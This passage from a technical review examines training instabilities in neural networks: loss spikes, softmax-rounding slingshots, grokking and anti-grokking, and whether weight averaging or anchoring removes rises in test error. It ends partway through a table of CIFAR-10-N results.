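Spikes can also occur without changing curvature or a slow-moving v. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) produced them with plain SGD on linear regression, where the loss is convex and its curvature never changes. The model multiplies the inputs by a fixed random matrix to get 1,024 features and learns one weight for each. The i-th input has a typical size of i^(−α), so a larger exponent α concentrates more of the variation in the first few inputs. Tian and Paquette call such data heavy-tailed.

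With α = 0.3, raising the learning rate made the validation loss diverge without any spikes first. With α = 0.9, the loss spiked under both SGD and Adam at learning rates just below the point of divergence.

The spikes come from random error in the gradients. Each small batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, and these errors build up, so the weights wander around the path that full-batch training would take. Each direction adds to the loss in proportion to its curvature times the squared distance the weights have wandered along it. If many directions have similar curvature, their random ups and downs average out and the loss curve is smooth. If a few directions dominate, the loss surges whenever the weights wander far along one of them, then falls as the gradients pull the weights back. A learning rate close to divergence makes the wandering large enough to see in the loss curve.

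The dividing line is at α = 0.5 because the curvatures fall off roughly as i^(−2α), a series that has a finite sum only when α is above 0.5. Above that line, the largest curvature keeps a fixed share of the total however big the model gets. If 1,024 curvatures followed the formula exactly, the first would make up 53% of the total at α = 0.9, but under 3% at α = 0.3. The dividing line comes from theory, as the published comparison uses only α = 0.3 and α = 0.9. Tian and Paquette point out that word frequencies in natural language correspond to an exponent of almost exactly 0.5.

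They also trained transformers with 1.3 billion weights on web text. Training was smooth with β₂ = 0.95 but spiked with β₂ = 0.999. Two of the runs that spiked used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The small fluctuations in training loss matched between the two runs, but the spikes came at different steps, so a bad batch can't be the whole cause. This casts some doubt on the remedy Google's engineers used for PaLM, which was to skip the batch that seemed to set off a spike. A batch might still trigger a spike in a network that is already close to unstable.

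To test the theory, Tian and Paquette took checkpoints from step 21,000 and replaced individual layers with matching quadratic models. They measured each layer's inputs, average gradient, gradient noise and overall curvature, then fed Adam random gradients with the same statistics. Simulating 1,500 steps of one layer took about five seconds on an ordinary processor. The simulations showed clear bumps for both spiky runs and were smoother for the normal run.

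The simulations didn't predict when a spike would happen. Their bumps moved when the random seed changed, and only one of the two spiky runs spiked in the first 1,000 steps after the checkpoint. Simulations of the regression model also exaggerated spikes when batches were large. With batches of 64, the real loss exceeded a chosen level on 3.5% of steps, while the simulated loss exceeded it on more than a third. In the transformers, the measured changes in some layers were much too large for a quadratic model to explain.

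The transformer experiment doesn't separate this explanation from Bai's, because raising β₂ to 0.999 also makes v slower to react. Tian and Paquette found that the same change also made the layers' inputs more heavy-tailed, and they don't know why. Both mechanisms may well be at work. An experiment could try to separate them by holding v steady while varying how heavy-tailed the inputs are.

Tian and Paquette also derived a rule for choosing β₂:

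β₂ ≈ 1 − √(ηT/√N)

T is the average curvature per weight, and N is the mean squared gradient over a batch. By their estimate, the effect of an error in the gradient lasts for about √N/(ηT) steps, and the rule sets v's memory to roughly the square root of that number. Under this rule, β₂ should rise as the learning rate falls during training, and they fitted a schedule that rises from 0.982 to 0.992. This schedule gave a final validation loss of 2.4404, compared with 2.4421 for a constant 0.95. But a constant 0.982 reached 2.4405 without spiking, so nearly all of the gain came from the better starting value rather than the schedule. A constant 0.992 brought the spikes back and ended at 2.4502. Since 0.95 also did worse than 0.982, lowering β₂ as far as possible is not ideal either, at least for this model.

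### Signs that a rise is this kind of spike

When unstable steps cause a spike, training loss jumps along with test loss because the weights have moved somewhere that fits the training data worse. This doesn't happen in the usual mid-training rise in test loss. Telling the two apart requires the loss over the whole training set, or at least a fixed sample of it, because a difficult batch can raise the logged loss for a step without any instability. Training classification error is a poor substitute because it can stay at zero through a small spike.

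The timing of these spikes also varies with the random seed, as it did in the two transformer runs, so averaging many runs should smooth them out. Stephenson and Lee's mid-training peak remained after averaging over ten runs, and Pezeshki's after averaging over 50. Randomly timed spikes are therefore an unlikely explanation for these peaks, although an instability that always began at about the same epoch would also leave a peak in the average.

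Smaller steps suppress the spike, but the right way to shrink them depends on the optimiser. With gradient descent, halving the learning rate doubles the limit on sharpness, which helps until sharpness reaches the new limit. With Adam, a lower learning rate may only postpone the spike, so lowering β₂ or raising ε is a better test for instability. If a rise in error returns later in an Adam run with a lower learning rate, instability could still be the cause.

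## Why can a network that already generalises get worse?

A network's weights usually keep changing after it has fitted every training example. With Adam, the steps can stay full-size even when the gradients are tiny. Researchers have found two problems this late in training. One is a series of loss spikes, which recent experiments trace to rounding errors in the loss calculation. The other is a lasting collapse in test accuracy, whose cause is still unknown. Most of the evidence on both comes from networks that show grokking.

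### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, in which a network's test accuracy becomes good only late in training. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as on a clock. Each network saw the answers for some pairs of numbers and had to work out the rest. It first memorised the pairs it had seen, and much later learned the rule. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking on other kinds of data has required starting weights far larger than usual.

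### The slingshot effect

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular division using Adam without weight decay. The model fitted the training set by about step 300, but its validation accuracy didn't start to improve until after step 100,000.

Once the network had fitted the training set, it went through a repeating cycle. The last layer's weights grew quickly while the training loss stayed low and the features feeding into that layer barely changed. Then the loss spiked, the network misclassified some training examples, and the weights stopped growing. The features changed rapidly, and validation accuracy often jumped. After a while the weights began to grow again. The cycle also appeared with AdamW and RMSProp, which are close relatives of Adam, but not with SGD.

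Thilak and colleagues suggested that the growing weights carry the network into a steeply curved region of the loss surface, from which it jumps elsewhere. They also claimed that slingshots help networks generalise, because without regularisation, grokking happened almost only when a slingshot began. When they raised ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared and the network showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 steps. But a large ε also shrinks Adam's steps once the gradients fall well below it, so the network may have failed to generalise simply because its weights were barely changing.

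### How rounding sets off a spike

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that slingshots come from limited numerical precision. Most training uses 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so adding anything much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1.

This matters in softmax, the formula that turns class scores into probabilities. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 20 and two wrong classes a score of 0. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + 2e⁻²⁰), and 2e⁻²⁰ is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the denominator to 1, so the probability becomes 1. The gradient for the correct class, which is its probability minus 1, is exactly 0. Each wrong class still has a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, because the computer can store a number that small when it isn't added to 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this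 softmax collapse. In 32-bit arithmetic it begins when the correct score leads the others by about 16.

The gradients for all the classes should add up to zero, and now they don't. To see the consequence, let W be the average of the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, and let μ be the average feature vector that this layer receives. With exact arithmetic, gradient descent on the cross-entropy never changes W. After softmax collapse, each step makes these changes:

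change in W = −(ηr/K) μ

change in μ = −ηr W

W moves away from μ, and μ then moves away from W, so each makes the other grow. Both end up growing by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step, where K is the number of classes, η is the learning rate and r is the total probability left on the wrong classes. The derivation assumes the features can move freely and that the classes are neatly arranged in feature space, as they often are late in training.

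With ten classes, r = 10⁻⁷ and η = 0.001, plain gradient descent would need about 22 billion steps to double W and μ. Adam's effective learning rate can approach η/ε, which is 100,000 with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, and at that rate doubling takes about 220 steps.

This growth doesn't raise the loss at first, but it moves some examples faster than others, so examples of the same class spread apart. Eventually the correct class's lead shrinks below 16 for some of them, and the gradient for that class suddenly comes back. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's average of squared gradients is still tiny, so the next step moves each weight by about 0.0004. The measured steps grew from about 0.00001 before the spike to match this estimate, and the loss rose to the level of random guessing.

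### Tests of the rounding explanation

In the most direct test, the loss calculation used 64-bit numbers while the rest of the network stayed in 32 bits, and the spikes disappeared. They also disappeared when Liu and colleagues subtracted the average gradient across classes, which forces the gradients to sum to zero again.

In another test, they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero. A spike occurred at about the same epoch as with Adam, but this run never recovered. So the spike needs huge steps, which don't have to come from an adaptive optimiser.

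On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs with four types of network but not in ResNet18. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to r, which fell too quickly in ResNet18 for the growth to build up.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provide independent support in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. If s is the sum of the wrong classes' exponentials divided by that of the correct class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is 1/(1 + s) − 1. They rewrote this as −s/(1 + s), which is mathematically equal but doesn't round to zero when s is tiny. With this change, 32-bit training no longer produced slingshots.

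Their experiments also showed that subtracting the average gradient stops the spikes but can leave learning stalled, because it restores only a small part of the correct class's gradient. In one addition task, test accuracy with this method stayed below 50% when ε was 10⁻¹² or smaller, while the rewritten formula gave about 99%.

Visible slingshots are rare in ordinary training. When Liu and colleagues trained one network with batches of 256 images, about half the examples had exactly zero loss after a million steps, but the others kept Adam's averages from collapsing and no spike followed. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each step had zero loss. Higher precision made one symptom worse in this model, with the average score reaching 498 when the loss was calculated in 64 bits, compared with 183 in 32 bits. Liu and colleagues think that this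 growth happens because some words are much more frequent than others, and that rounding partly limits it.

### Is this the edge of stability?

Liu and colleagues give several reasons for separating slingshots from the edge of stability. One is their proof that, with cross-entropy, sharpness falls towards zero as the predictions approach certainty, so it should end up far below 2/η. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Adam's limit depends on its effective learning rate. With Adam's default momentum, the limit is 38 divided by that rate, so at an effective rate of 100,000 any sharpness above 0.00038 is too high.

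A better reason comes from a narrow network that had spikes both early and late in training. Repeating the run with 64-bit numbers removed the late spikes but not the early ones, which came while sharpness was still high. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, prevented softmax collapse but kept sharpness from vanishing, and edge-of-stability spikes appeared.

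So rounding starts the late spikes, but they still depend on an optimiser that takes far too large a step when a gradient returns. Similar spikes can start without rounding. The blog post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes them with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every example is correct by a fixed margin. The gradient is then also zero, and Adam's average of squared gradients decays. Weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until an example falls back inside the margin. Its gradient returns, and the optimiser again takes far too large a step.

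Raising ε, the previous section's test for instability, can't distinguish these cases because it limits Adam's largest steps whatever makes the gradient disappear. With weight decay, a larger ε can also keep the network from becoming confident enough for softmax collapse. Repeating the run with a 64-bit loss calculation directly tests whether rounding is the cause.

### Do slingshots help a network generalise?

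Slingshots may restart learning in a network that rounding errors have stalled, but a network with accurate gradients doesn't need them. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports that softmax collapse stops grokking, and that networks grok without weight decay or any other regularisation once a modified softmax prevents the collapse.

The parity experiments in *the slingshot helps with learning* fit this view. Across 100 runs, the median log change in test loss was −0.44 over a slingshot and −0.04 over an equally long stretch without one. Jumps of the same size in random directions gave −0.37, which was not significantly different from the slingshot result, so much of the benefit may come from moving at all, whatever the direction.

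Barron and colleagues found that slingshots can also sharply reduce test accuracy. They trained a network without weight decay or layer normalisation to compute a² + b² modulo 97, and a single spike cut its test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the rewritten formula, training continued smoothly and test accuracy reached 85%. In a task with weight decay, accuracy averaged 94% with the standard formula and 100% with the rewritten one. They suggest that slingshots look helpful mainly in networks with layer normalisation and no weight decay, where each spike enlarges the weights and so acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate.

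### Anti-grokking

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) first reported the digit classifier's late fall to about 50% test accuracy and named it anti-grokking. They trained the three-layer classifier on 1,000 images for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data, using AdamW without weight decay and starting weights 8 times their usual size. Anti-grokking differs from ungrokking, an earlier effect in which a network loses its ability to generalise when researchers retrain it on fewer examples.

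In 2026, Prakash and Martin added a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy fell from 100% at the best checkpoint to 60% after the collapse. Both networks lost much of what they had learned, but far from all of it. Prakash and Martin describe both collapses as a return to chance, but guessing would give 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the addition task. The collapse on digits doesn't depend on the exact starting scale. When they multiplied the starting weights by 4 instead of 8, average test accuracy still fell from 89% in the good phase to 62% in the late phase.

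With a weight decay of 0.01, the digit network's test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then levelled off. Prakash and Martin did not report a similar comparison for the transformer.

### Correlation traps and α

Prakash and Martin look for signs of the collapse in the weights alone, using a tool called WeightWatcher. One sign is what they call a correlation trap. The tool shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in how they are arranged. It then calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where W is now the shuffled matrix and N is its longer side. For random entries with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues should lie below

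σ²(1 + √γ)²

where γ is the shorter side divided by the longer one. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue far above this edge.

Shuffling removes the arrangement of the weights, so a trap must come from their values. A single weight can cause one if it is large enough, which in the digit network's 200 by 784 first layer means about 42 standard deviations from zero. After the collapse, that layer had a weight of about −14.8, roughly 90 times the standard deviation of its starting weights.

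The other sign, α, describes the eigenvalues before shuffling. WeightWatcher fits a curve of the form λ^(−α) to the largest ones, so a smaller α means a few very large eigenvalues dominate. In the theory behind the tool, which Martin helped to develop, an α of 2 is ideal, lower values indicate overfitting, and values above about 5 or 6 mean the layer has learned little.

| Measurement | Before grokking | Best phase | After collapse |
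|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Addition: average test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Addition: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

The 2025 paper said that an α below 2 always precedes the collapse. The addition results contradict this, because α rose and ended close to its value before grokking. Prakash and Martin now treat traps as the main signal and interpret the higher α as a sign of forgetting rather than overfitting. Because α can move either way, it is hard to use as a warning.

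Traps separate the phases better, but they can appear without a collapse. The digit network trained with weight decay still had two traps in its first layer and one in its second, although its test accuracy had barely dropped. Prakash and Martin also found traps and many layers with α below 2 in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, but did not show that these layers hurt performance. They did not remove the traps from a collapsed network to see whether test accuracy recovered, so traps may be a by-product of the collapse.

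### What causes the collapse?

Softmax collapse cannot explain the digit result, because that network used squared error, which involves no softmax, and 64-bit numbers throughout. The cause of the addition result is less clear, because Prakash and Martin don't state the loss function, optimiser or precision for that run. If it used cross-entropy in 32 bits, a damaging slingshot like the one Barron and colleagues saw would be a serious candidate explanation.

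Adam's ordinary instability could explain the digit result, because with squared error the curvature doesn't vanish as the gradients shrink. 64-bit numbers don't prevent this instability and could even let the gradients shrink further.

An experiment in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, December 2026) makes this explanation more likely. The researchers were studying whether very long training protects networks against tiny, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. They also trained on 1,000 digits for 10 million steps, with layers of 200 neurons, batches of 200 and squared error. With Adam's default settings, the training loss became very unstable and accuracy deteriorated. More and more neurons died, meaning they output zero for every training image.

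Raising Adam's ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ kept the loss stable. So did switching to AMSGrad, a version of Adam that never lets the average of squared gradients in its denominator fall below its previous maximum. With plain SGD, the loss stayed stable for 20 million steps. The instability recurred with different starting weights and different samples of digits.

This is the closest we have to an independent replication, but it isn't a direct one. Van den Beemt and colleagues used four layers and twice the learning rate, and they don't discuss anti-grokking. Their training accuracy seems to have fallen too, since they contrast this run with a cross-entropy run in which it didn't, whereas Prakash and Martin's network still classified every training example correctly. A milder version of the same instability could leave training accuracy intact, but Prakash and Martin don't report training loss, so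 we can't tell whether it spiked.

A slow drift of the weights would also be consistent with the collapse. The digit network has about 199,000 weights, while 1,000 images with ten outputs each impose only 10,000 constraints. The weights can therefore change in many ways that hardly affect the training predictions but could ruin the test predictions. Plain gradient descent moves the weights little in these directions, but Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so its steps move the weights further in these directions. The collapse lasted 9 million steps, which was long enough for such a drift, since a weight moving in full-size steps of 0.0005 could go from 0 to −14.8 in about 30,000 steps.

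The result with weight decay suggests that the growth of the weights matters, but it doesn't show whether drift or instability causes that growth. At the settings Prakash and Martin used, weight decay alone would shrink any weight by about 63% every 200,000 steps, so it would gradually erase very large weights whether they came from slow drift or sudden jumps.

Prakash and Martin prefer a third explanation, that the digit network starts to memorise particular training examples. After the collapse, the dominant pattern in its first layer looked like an 8, and some neurons' weights looked like clear digits. When the network was at its best, that layer had only a smooth ring-shaped pattern. A smooth change in what the network has learned could in principle raise test error without instability, as happened late in training in the linear example. But the digit shapes are weak evidence of memorisation,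 because the gradient for a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of training images, so a few oversized steps could also leave digit-like marks on the weights.

The transformer's weights suggest that the rule survived the collapse. Networks that learn modular addition often represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. At the best checkpoint, six frequencies accounted for about 89% of the strength of the input layer's representation of the numbers. After the collapse, the same six accounted for only 12%. They still dominated the average pattern in the network's answers, and were much stronger there than before. This looks more like a working rule with a lot of added noise than a new rule, though it doesn't show where the noise came from.

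Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would separate these explanations. One could restart the digit network from its best checkpoint, at about 1 million steps, and train one copy with AdamW and another with AMSGrad, recording the training loss at every step. If only the AdamW copy collapsed, and its test accuracy dropped at each spike in training loss, instability would be the likely cause. AMSGrad would also slow a drift that produced no spikes, so a collapse without spikes would point to drift or memorisation instead. Shrinking the few largest weights in the collapsed network would then show whether those weights were lowering its test accuracy.

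## What would it prove if averaging or anchoring removed a rise?

If averaging a network's checkpoints removes a rise in test error, the rise may have come from either unstable steps or stable learning. Averaging cancels oscillation, but it also produces a network that has learned less, and that alone can remove a rise. Anchoring has the same problem, because it adds a term to training that pulls the weights or predictions towards an earlier state of the same run.

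Two kinds of averaging are common. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes an equal average of the weights of several checkpoints. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running average and updates it with

average_new = α · average + (1 − α) · w

so that it gradually forgets older weights. Its memory is about 1/(1 − α) steps. Neither method affects the run itself unless someone copies the averaged weights back into the network.

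### When the inference is sound

In the one-weight example with learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature 20, each step multiplies the weight by −1. A weight that starts at 1 jumps to −1, then back to 1, and its loss stays at 10. The average of any two consecutive weights is 0, where the loss is 0. In this case, averaging removes the entire error, and overshooting was the cause.

Random batches produce a less regular jitter, which averaging also reduces. If the curvature is 1 and the gradient noise has variance 1, the weight ends up scattered around the minimum with a variance of 0.053. Averaging the weight over 1,000 steps reduces the variance to about 0.001.

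*Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?* (Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect on losses that aren't simple bowls. SGD with large steps cannot settle into narrow dips, so it behaves as if it were minimising a smoothed version of the loss, and it keeps oscillating around the smoothed loss's minimum. In one example, the loss is ½w² plus a small hump of width δ at zero. With step size η and noise of size r, SGD stays at least roughly ηr from zero, while the average ends up within about δ²/(ηr) of it. The proof that averaging helps substantially requires the oscillation to be neither too small nor too large. If it is too large, the slope is no longer close to linear across the region SGD visits, and the average can miss the minimum.

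Conversely, a rise that survives averaging may still come from instability. With a curvature of 21, the weight in the first example diverges and reaches about 117 after 50 steps. The average of all its positions is only 1.2 at that point, but it also grows, reaching about 71 by step 100.

### Averaging also delays learning

Suppose a weight approaches its minimum smoothly, covering 10% of the remaining distance at each step. After 100 steps it has covered 99.997% of the original distance. The average of all its positions has covered only 90%, because it still includes the early ones. Block and Zhang (2025) call this shortfall lag in *EMA Without the Lag*. They studied fine-tuning language models with small batches, where jitter in the weights makes the quality of the generated text swing widely. In their experiments, an EMA smoothed the swings but also slowed the improvement.

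*Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average* (Li and Gu, 2025) shows that, in linear regression with a fresh example at each step, an EMA reduces noise only in directions where it also slows learning. SGD learns a direction with curvature λ at a rate of about ηλ per step. The EMA lowers the noise only where ηλ is larger than 1 − α, the rate at which it discounts old weights. In exactly those directions, the remaining error shrinks roughly like α^t instead of (1 − ηλ)^t.

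### The two-feature example with averaging

The two-feature linear model from earlier shows how much this delay matters, because its weights neither jitter nor overshoot. Averaging them simply replaces q = (1 − ηs²)^t, the unlearned share of each feature, with its average over the same steps. For an equal average of all steps from 0 to t, this is

q_avg = (1 − (1 − ηs²)^(t+1)) / ((t + 1)ηs²)

For an EMA, Li and Gu's formula gives

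q_EMA = (ηs²α^t − (1 − α)(1 − ηs²)^t) / (ηs² − (1 − α))

With ηs² = 0.05 for the fast feature and 0.001125 for the slow one, the excess risk follows these curves:

| Weights | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest step | 3.23 at step 16 | 3.83 at step 76 | 3.06 at step 670 |
| Equal average of all steps | 3.22 near step 39 | 3.47 near step 185 | 3.01 near step 1,450 |
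| EMA, α = 0.99 | 3.12 near step 119 | 3.29 near step 285 | 3.06 near step 765 |
| EMA, α = 0.995 | 2.96 near step 295 | 2.98, a plateau around step 550 | None visible |

The equal average shrinks the bump from 0.60 to 0.25 and makes every feature of the curve appear more than twice as late. The EMA with α = 0.995 almost removes the bump, and its lowest risk, 2.96, is below the original curve's minimum. An experimenter who saw only these results might well conclude that averaging had removed an instability, although there was none.

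The longer EMA works by making the averaged model learn the two features closer together in time. It limits the fast feature to a rate of about 0.005 per step, which is 4.4 times the slow feature's rate instead of 44 times. A gap of that size was also too small to produce double descent in the earlier example. The effect resembles Heckel and Yilmaz's remedy of giving each feature its own step size, but averaging leaves the training run unchanged. The risk still climbs towards 4.0 after the plateau, so averaging delays the late overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

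Correcting for the lag doesn't recover the original curve. Block and Zhang derive a correction that, for a single direction with curvature λ, adds (w_t − w_0)/(ηλt) to the average of the first t weights. On a quadratic loss without gradient noise, the corrected average equals the training minimum, however short the run. In the two-feature example, its excess risk would be 4.0 from the first step onwards, with no descent. The practical version of their method replaces the unknown curvatures with a single shrinking number, so it corrects the lag only approximately.

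A much shorter average is a better test. Averaging the last ten steps at the peak of the two-feature curve lowers the risk only from 3.830 to 3.827, though it would completely cancel an oscillation that flips sign at every step. If averaging ten steps removes most of a rise that took thousands, fast oscillation is a good explanation. If removing the rise takes an average nearly as long as the rise, delayed learning could explain the result just as well. A short average can still miss jitter in flat directions, where random errors last for about as long as learning takes.

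### Averaging as a form of weight decay

For one type of average, the link to regularisation is exact. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, give step k a weight proportional to ρ^k, with ρ slightly below 1, so early steps count most. This is the opposite of an EMA. Over a long run of linear regression from zero, the average unlearned share of a feature becomes

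λ/(s² + λ), where λ = (1 − ρ)/(ρη)

This matches the earlier formula for weight decay, which is ridge regression in a linear model. In the two-feature example, ρ = 0.957 corresponds to a λ of about 0.9, roughly the weight decay that removed the peak before.

Neu and Rosasco also describe their average as random early stopping. It equals, only in expectation, the weights from stopping at a random step, here after about 22 steps on average. When this regularisation is strong, a few early steps dominate the average, so the result can vary more with the random batches than an equal average would. The same average can therefore remove a structural peak while increasing jitter.

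An equal average of t steps approximates ridge regression with a λ between 1/(ηt) and 2/(ηt), depending on the feature, so the regularisation weakens as training goes on. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*, extended the theory to other smooth losses with a single well-defined minimum. They saw a similar effect in image classifiers, which their proofs don't cover. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, report that EMA networks largely avoid memorising wrong labels, so averaging does more than cancel jitter in deep networks too.

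### Averaging can lower a peak when nothing has been trained step by step

Averaging can lower a peak even when there is no training run. Chen, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Double Descent, Ensemble Emergence, and Large Model Averaging in High-Dimensional Multimodel Prediction*, combined linear regressions of many sizes. They solved each one directly by least squares, so no optimisation step could overshoot. Averaging the models equally lowered the model-wise peak compared with a single model but did not remove it. They had to leave out the model exactly at the interpolation threshold, because its infinite variance would have ruined the average.

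They then gave each model a weight inversely proportional to its variance, which flattened the peak. By their formulas, when the noise variance is 1, a model with half as many features as examples has a variance of 1, one with 90% as many has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 1. An equal average has a variance of 3, while inverse-variance weights reduce it to 1.08. Whether a peak survives averaging can therefore depend entirely on the weights.

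### Anchoring can forfeit the second descent

Anchoring usually adds a penalty of ½μ times the squared distance between the current weights and those of an earlier checkpoint, the anchor. In the linear model, the unlearned share of a feature then settles at μ/(s² + μ) times its share at the anchor. This fraction is small for the fast feature and much larger for the slow one, so the penalty mostly holds back the slow feature, which produces the second descent.

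Suppose that the anchor is the checkpoint at step 16, the first minimum, where the excess risk is 3.23:

| Strength μ | Peak after the anchor | Final excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.83 | 4.00, after a minimum of 3.06 |
| 0.02 | 3.81 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 | 3.74 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 3.41 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

At μ = 10 the rise is almost gone, but the second descent is gone too, because the weights barely move. At μ = 0.1 the final risk is well below the unanchored run's 4.00 but above its second minimum. The best final result in the table, 3.02, comes from the weakest anchor, which leaves almost all of the peak. Removing more of the peak therefore doesn't reliably mean a better final model.

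If training instead anchors the predictions, giving equal weight to fitting the labels and matching the step-16 model's predictions, the unlearned share of each feature settles at half its step-16 value. Both features keep the same fraction, so the slow one is no longer held back more than the other. The risk rises to about 3.35 and then falls to 2.39, well below the original run's 3.06 but above the 2.12 that ideal step sizes allow.

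*Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) gives a theoretical analysis of anchoring when some labels are wrong, using a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. For very wide networks with squared-error loss, training with this penalty amounts to kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curved functions. The paper proves that such a network can learn to predict clean labels from noisy ones. The proof does not require training without the penalty to be unstable.

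Anchoring can make a simple instability worse. The penalty adds μ to the curvature in every direction, so plain gradient descent is stable only if λ + μ is below 2/η. With μ = 1, the weight that bounced between 1 and −1 would diverge. In a deep network, an anchor might still prevent instability by keeping the weights out of sharply curved regions. To check this, an experimenter would have to measure sharpness with and without the anchor.

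### Tests that separate the two readings

Other experiments can distinguish instability from structure more directly:

| Test | If instability causes the rise | If structure causes the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps, equal total training time | It shrinks or disappears | It keeps its height and takes more steps |
| Full-batch training | It disappears if random batches caused it, but overshooting can remain | It remains |
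| Loss on the whole training set | It rises or jumps along with test error | It keeps falling |
| Timing across random seeds | It often moves | It stays at about the same stage of training |
| Separate curves for clean and wrong labels | The fit to both gets worse | The fit to wrong labels improves as test error rises |
| Ensembling runs with different seeds | It shrinks if the runs are disturbed in different ways | The part that all runs share remains |

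To keep total training time equal in the first test, a learning rate ten times lower needs ten times as many steps. With too few steps, a structural peak may only seem to vanish, as in Liu and Flanigan's experiments. With Adam, the test should also vary β₂ or ε.

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculated the whole error curve of a random-feature model under gradient flow, which takes the first two tests to their limit by using the full training set and infinitely small steps. With twice as many features as examples, noisy labels and fairly large starting weights, the test error still showed a long bump when the penalty on large weights was small. So a bump can survive both tests, and a stronger penalty can remove a bump that overshooting didn't cause. The derivation relies on some unproved assumptions about very large random matrices, but its results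 closely match simulations.

The same experiment takes a lot of computation in a deep network. Full-batch training makes one update per epoch, so matching the 1.6 million updates of Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 runs would take 1.6 million passes through the data. Steps ten times smaller would take ten times as many passes. None of the deep-network studies of double descent described so far ran this test. It could be run on a smaller network and dataset, provided that ordinary training on them first produced a clear peak.

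The other tests take less compute, and the mid-training peak has already passed the timing test fairly well. For the label test, Kubo and colleagues scored each mislabelled image twice, against its wrong label and against its true one. Comparing the scores distinguishes a network that is memorising mistakes from one that is getting worse at everything. Their deepest network's results matched the structural reading. However, Kwag's experiments suggest that instability may also speed up memorising, so this test is best combined with smaller steps.

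Ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of separately trained networks, can cancel differences between runs, whereas averaging checkpoints mostly cancels jitter within one run. Its effect depends on whether the runs share their training data. In the two-feature example, the error comes from noise in the training set, and every run on that set fits the same noise, so an ensemble has exactly the same bump as a single run. If each of three models has its own training set of the same size, the variance is three times smaller and the bump disappears. A deep network falls between these cases, because its starting weights and batch order also affect which mistakes it makes on new images. The most informative experiment would train one ensemble on shared data and another on separate samples, then compare how much of the peak each removes.

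## Does averaging checkpoints remove the rise?

Averaging often flattens a rise in test error and sometimes removes it. But the averaged network can still get worse later, and occasionally averaging adds a rise that the original run didn't have. The most detailed experiments, from 2024, suggest that averaging cancels a lot of random jitter and also limits how much the network memorises wrong labels, so a flatter curve doesn't identify a single cause.

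### Training on human labelling mistakes

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, which contain the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs with labels from human annotators, including their mistakes. CIFAR-10-N has several sets of labels. In the noisiest set, about 40% are wrong, because its creators used an incorrect label whenever any of three annotators had given one. About 40% of the noisy CIFAR-100-N labels are also wrong.

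Ranjan's group trained the networks from pretrained weights with SGD for 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate smoothly from 0.1. With 40,000 training images and batches of 500, each run took 8,000 steps, compared with about 1.6 million in Nakkiran's experiments. They repeated each run eight times.

They saved a checkpoint after every epoch and averaged all of them from the first epoch onwards, whereas SWA usually skips the early part of a run. They also built ensembles by averaging the class scores of the eight networks at the same epoch. To correct for overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a single number chosen on the validation set. For a single network, this can change the test loss but not the classification error.

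### The peak gets flatter

With the noisiest CIFAR-10-N labels, single networks had their lowest test error at about epoch 5 and a higher error at epoch 50. With stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the network's error was lower at epoch 50 than at epoch 5. The single networks showed epoch-wise double descent, but the ensemble did not. More generally, SWA and ensembling both flattened the peak and produced much smoother error curves than single networks.

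The best time to stop training therefore depends on whether the experimenter evaluates the single network or the averaged one. The table gives test errors for both. All the averaged networks also use temperature scaling.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Best single network | SWA, stopped when the single network was best | SWA, stopped when the average was best | SWA and ensembling, stopped when the combination was best |
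|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-N, 0% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
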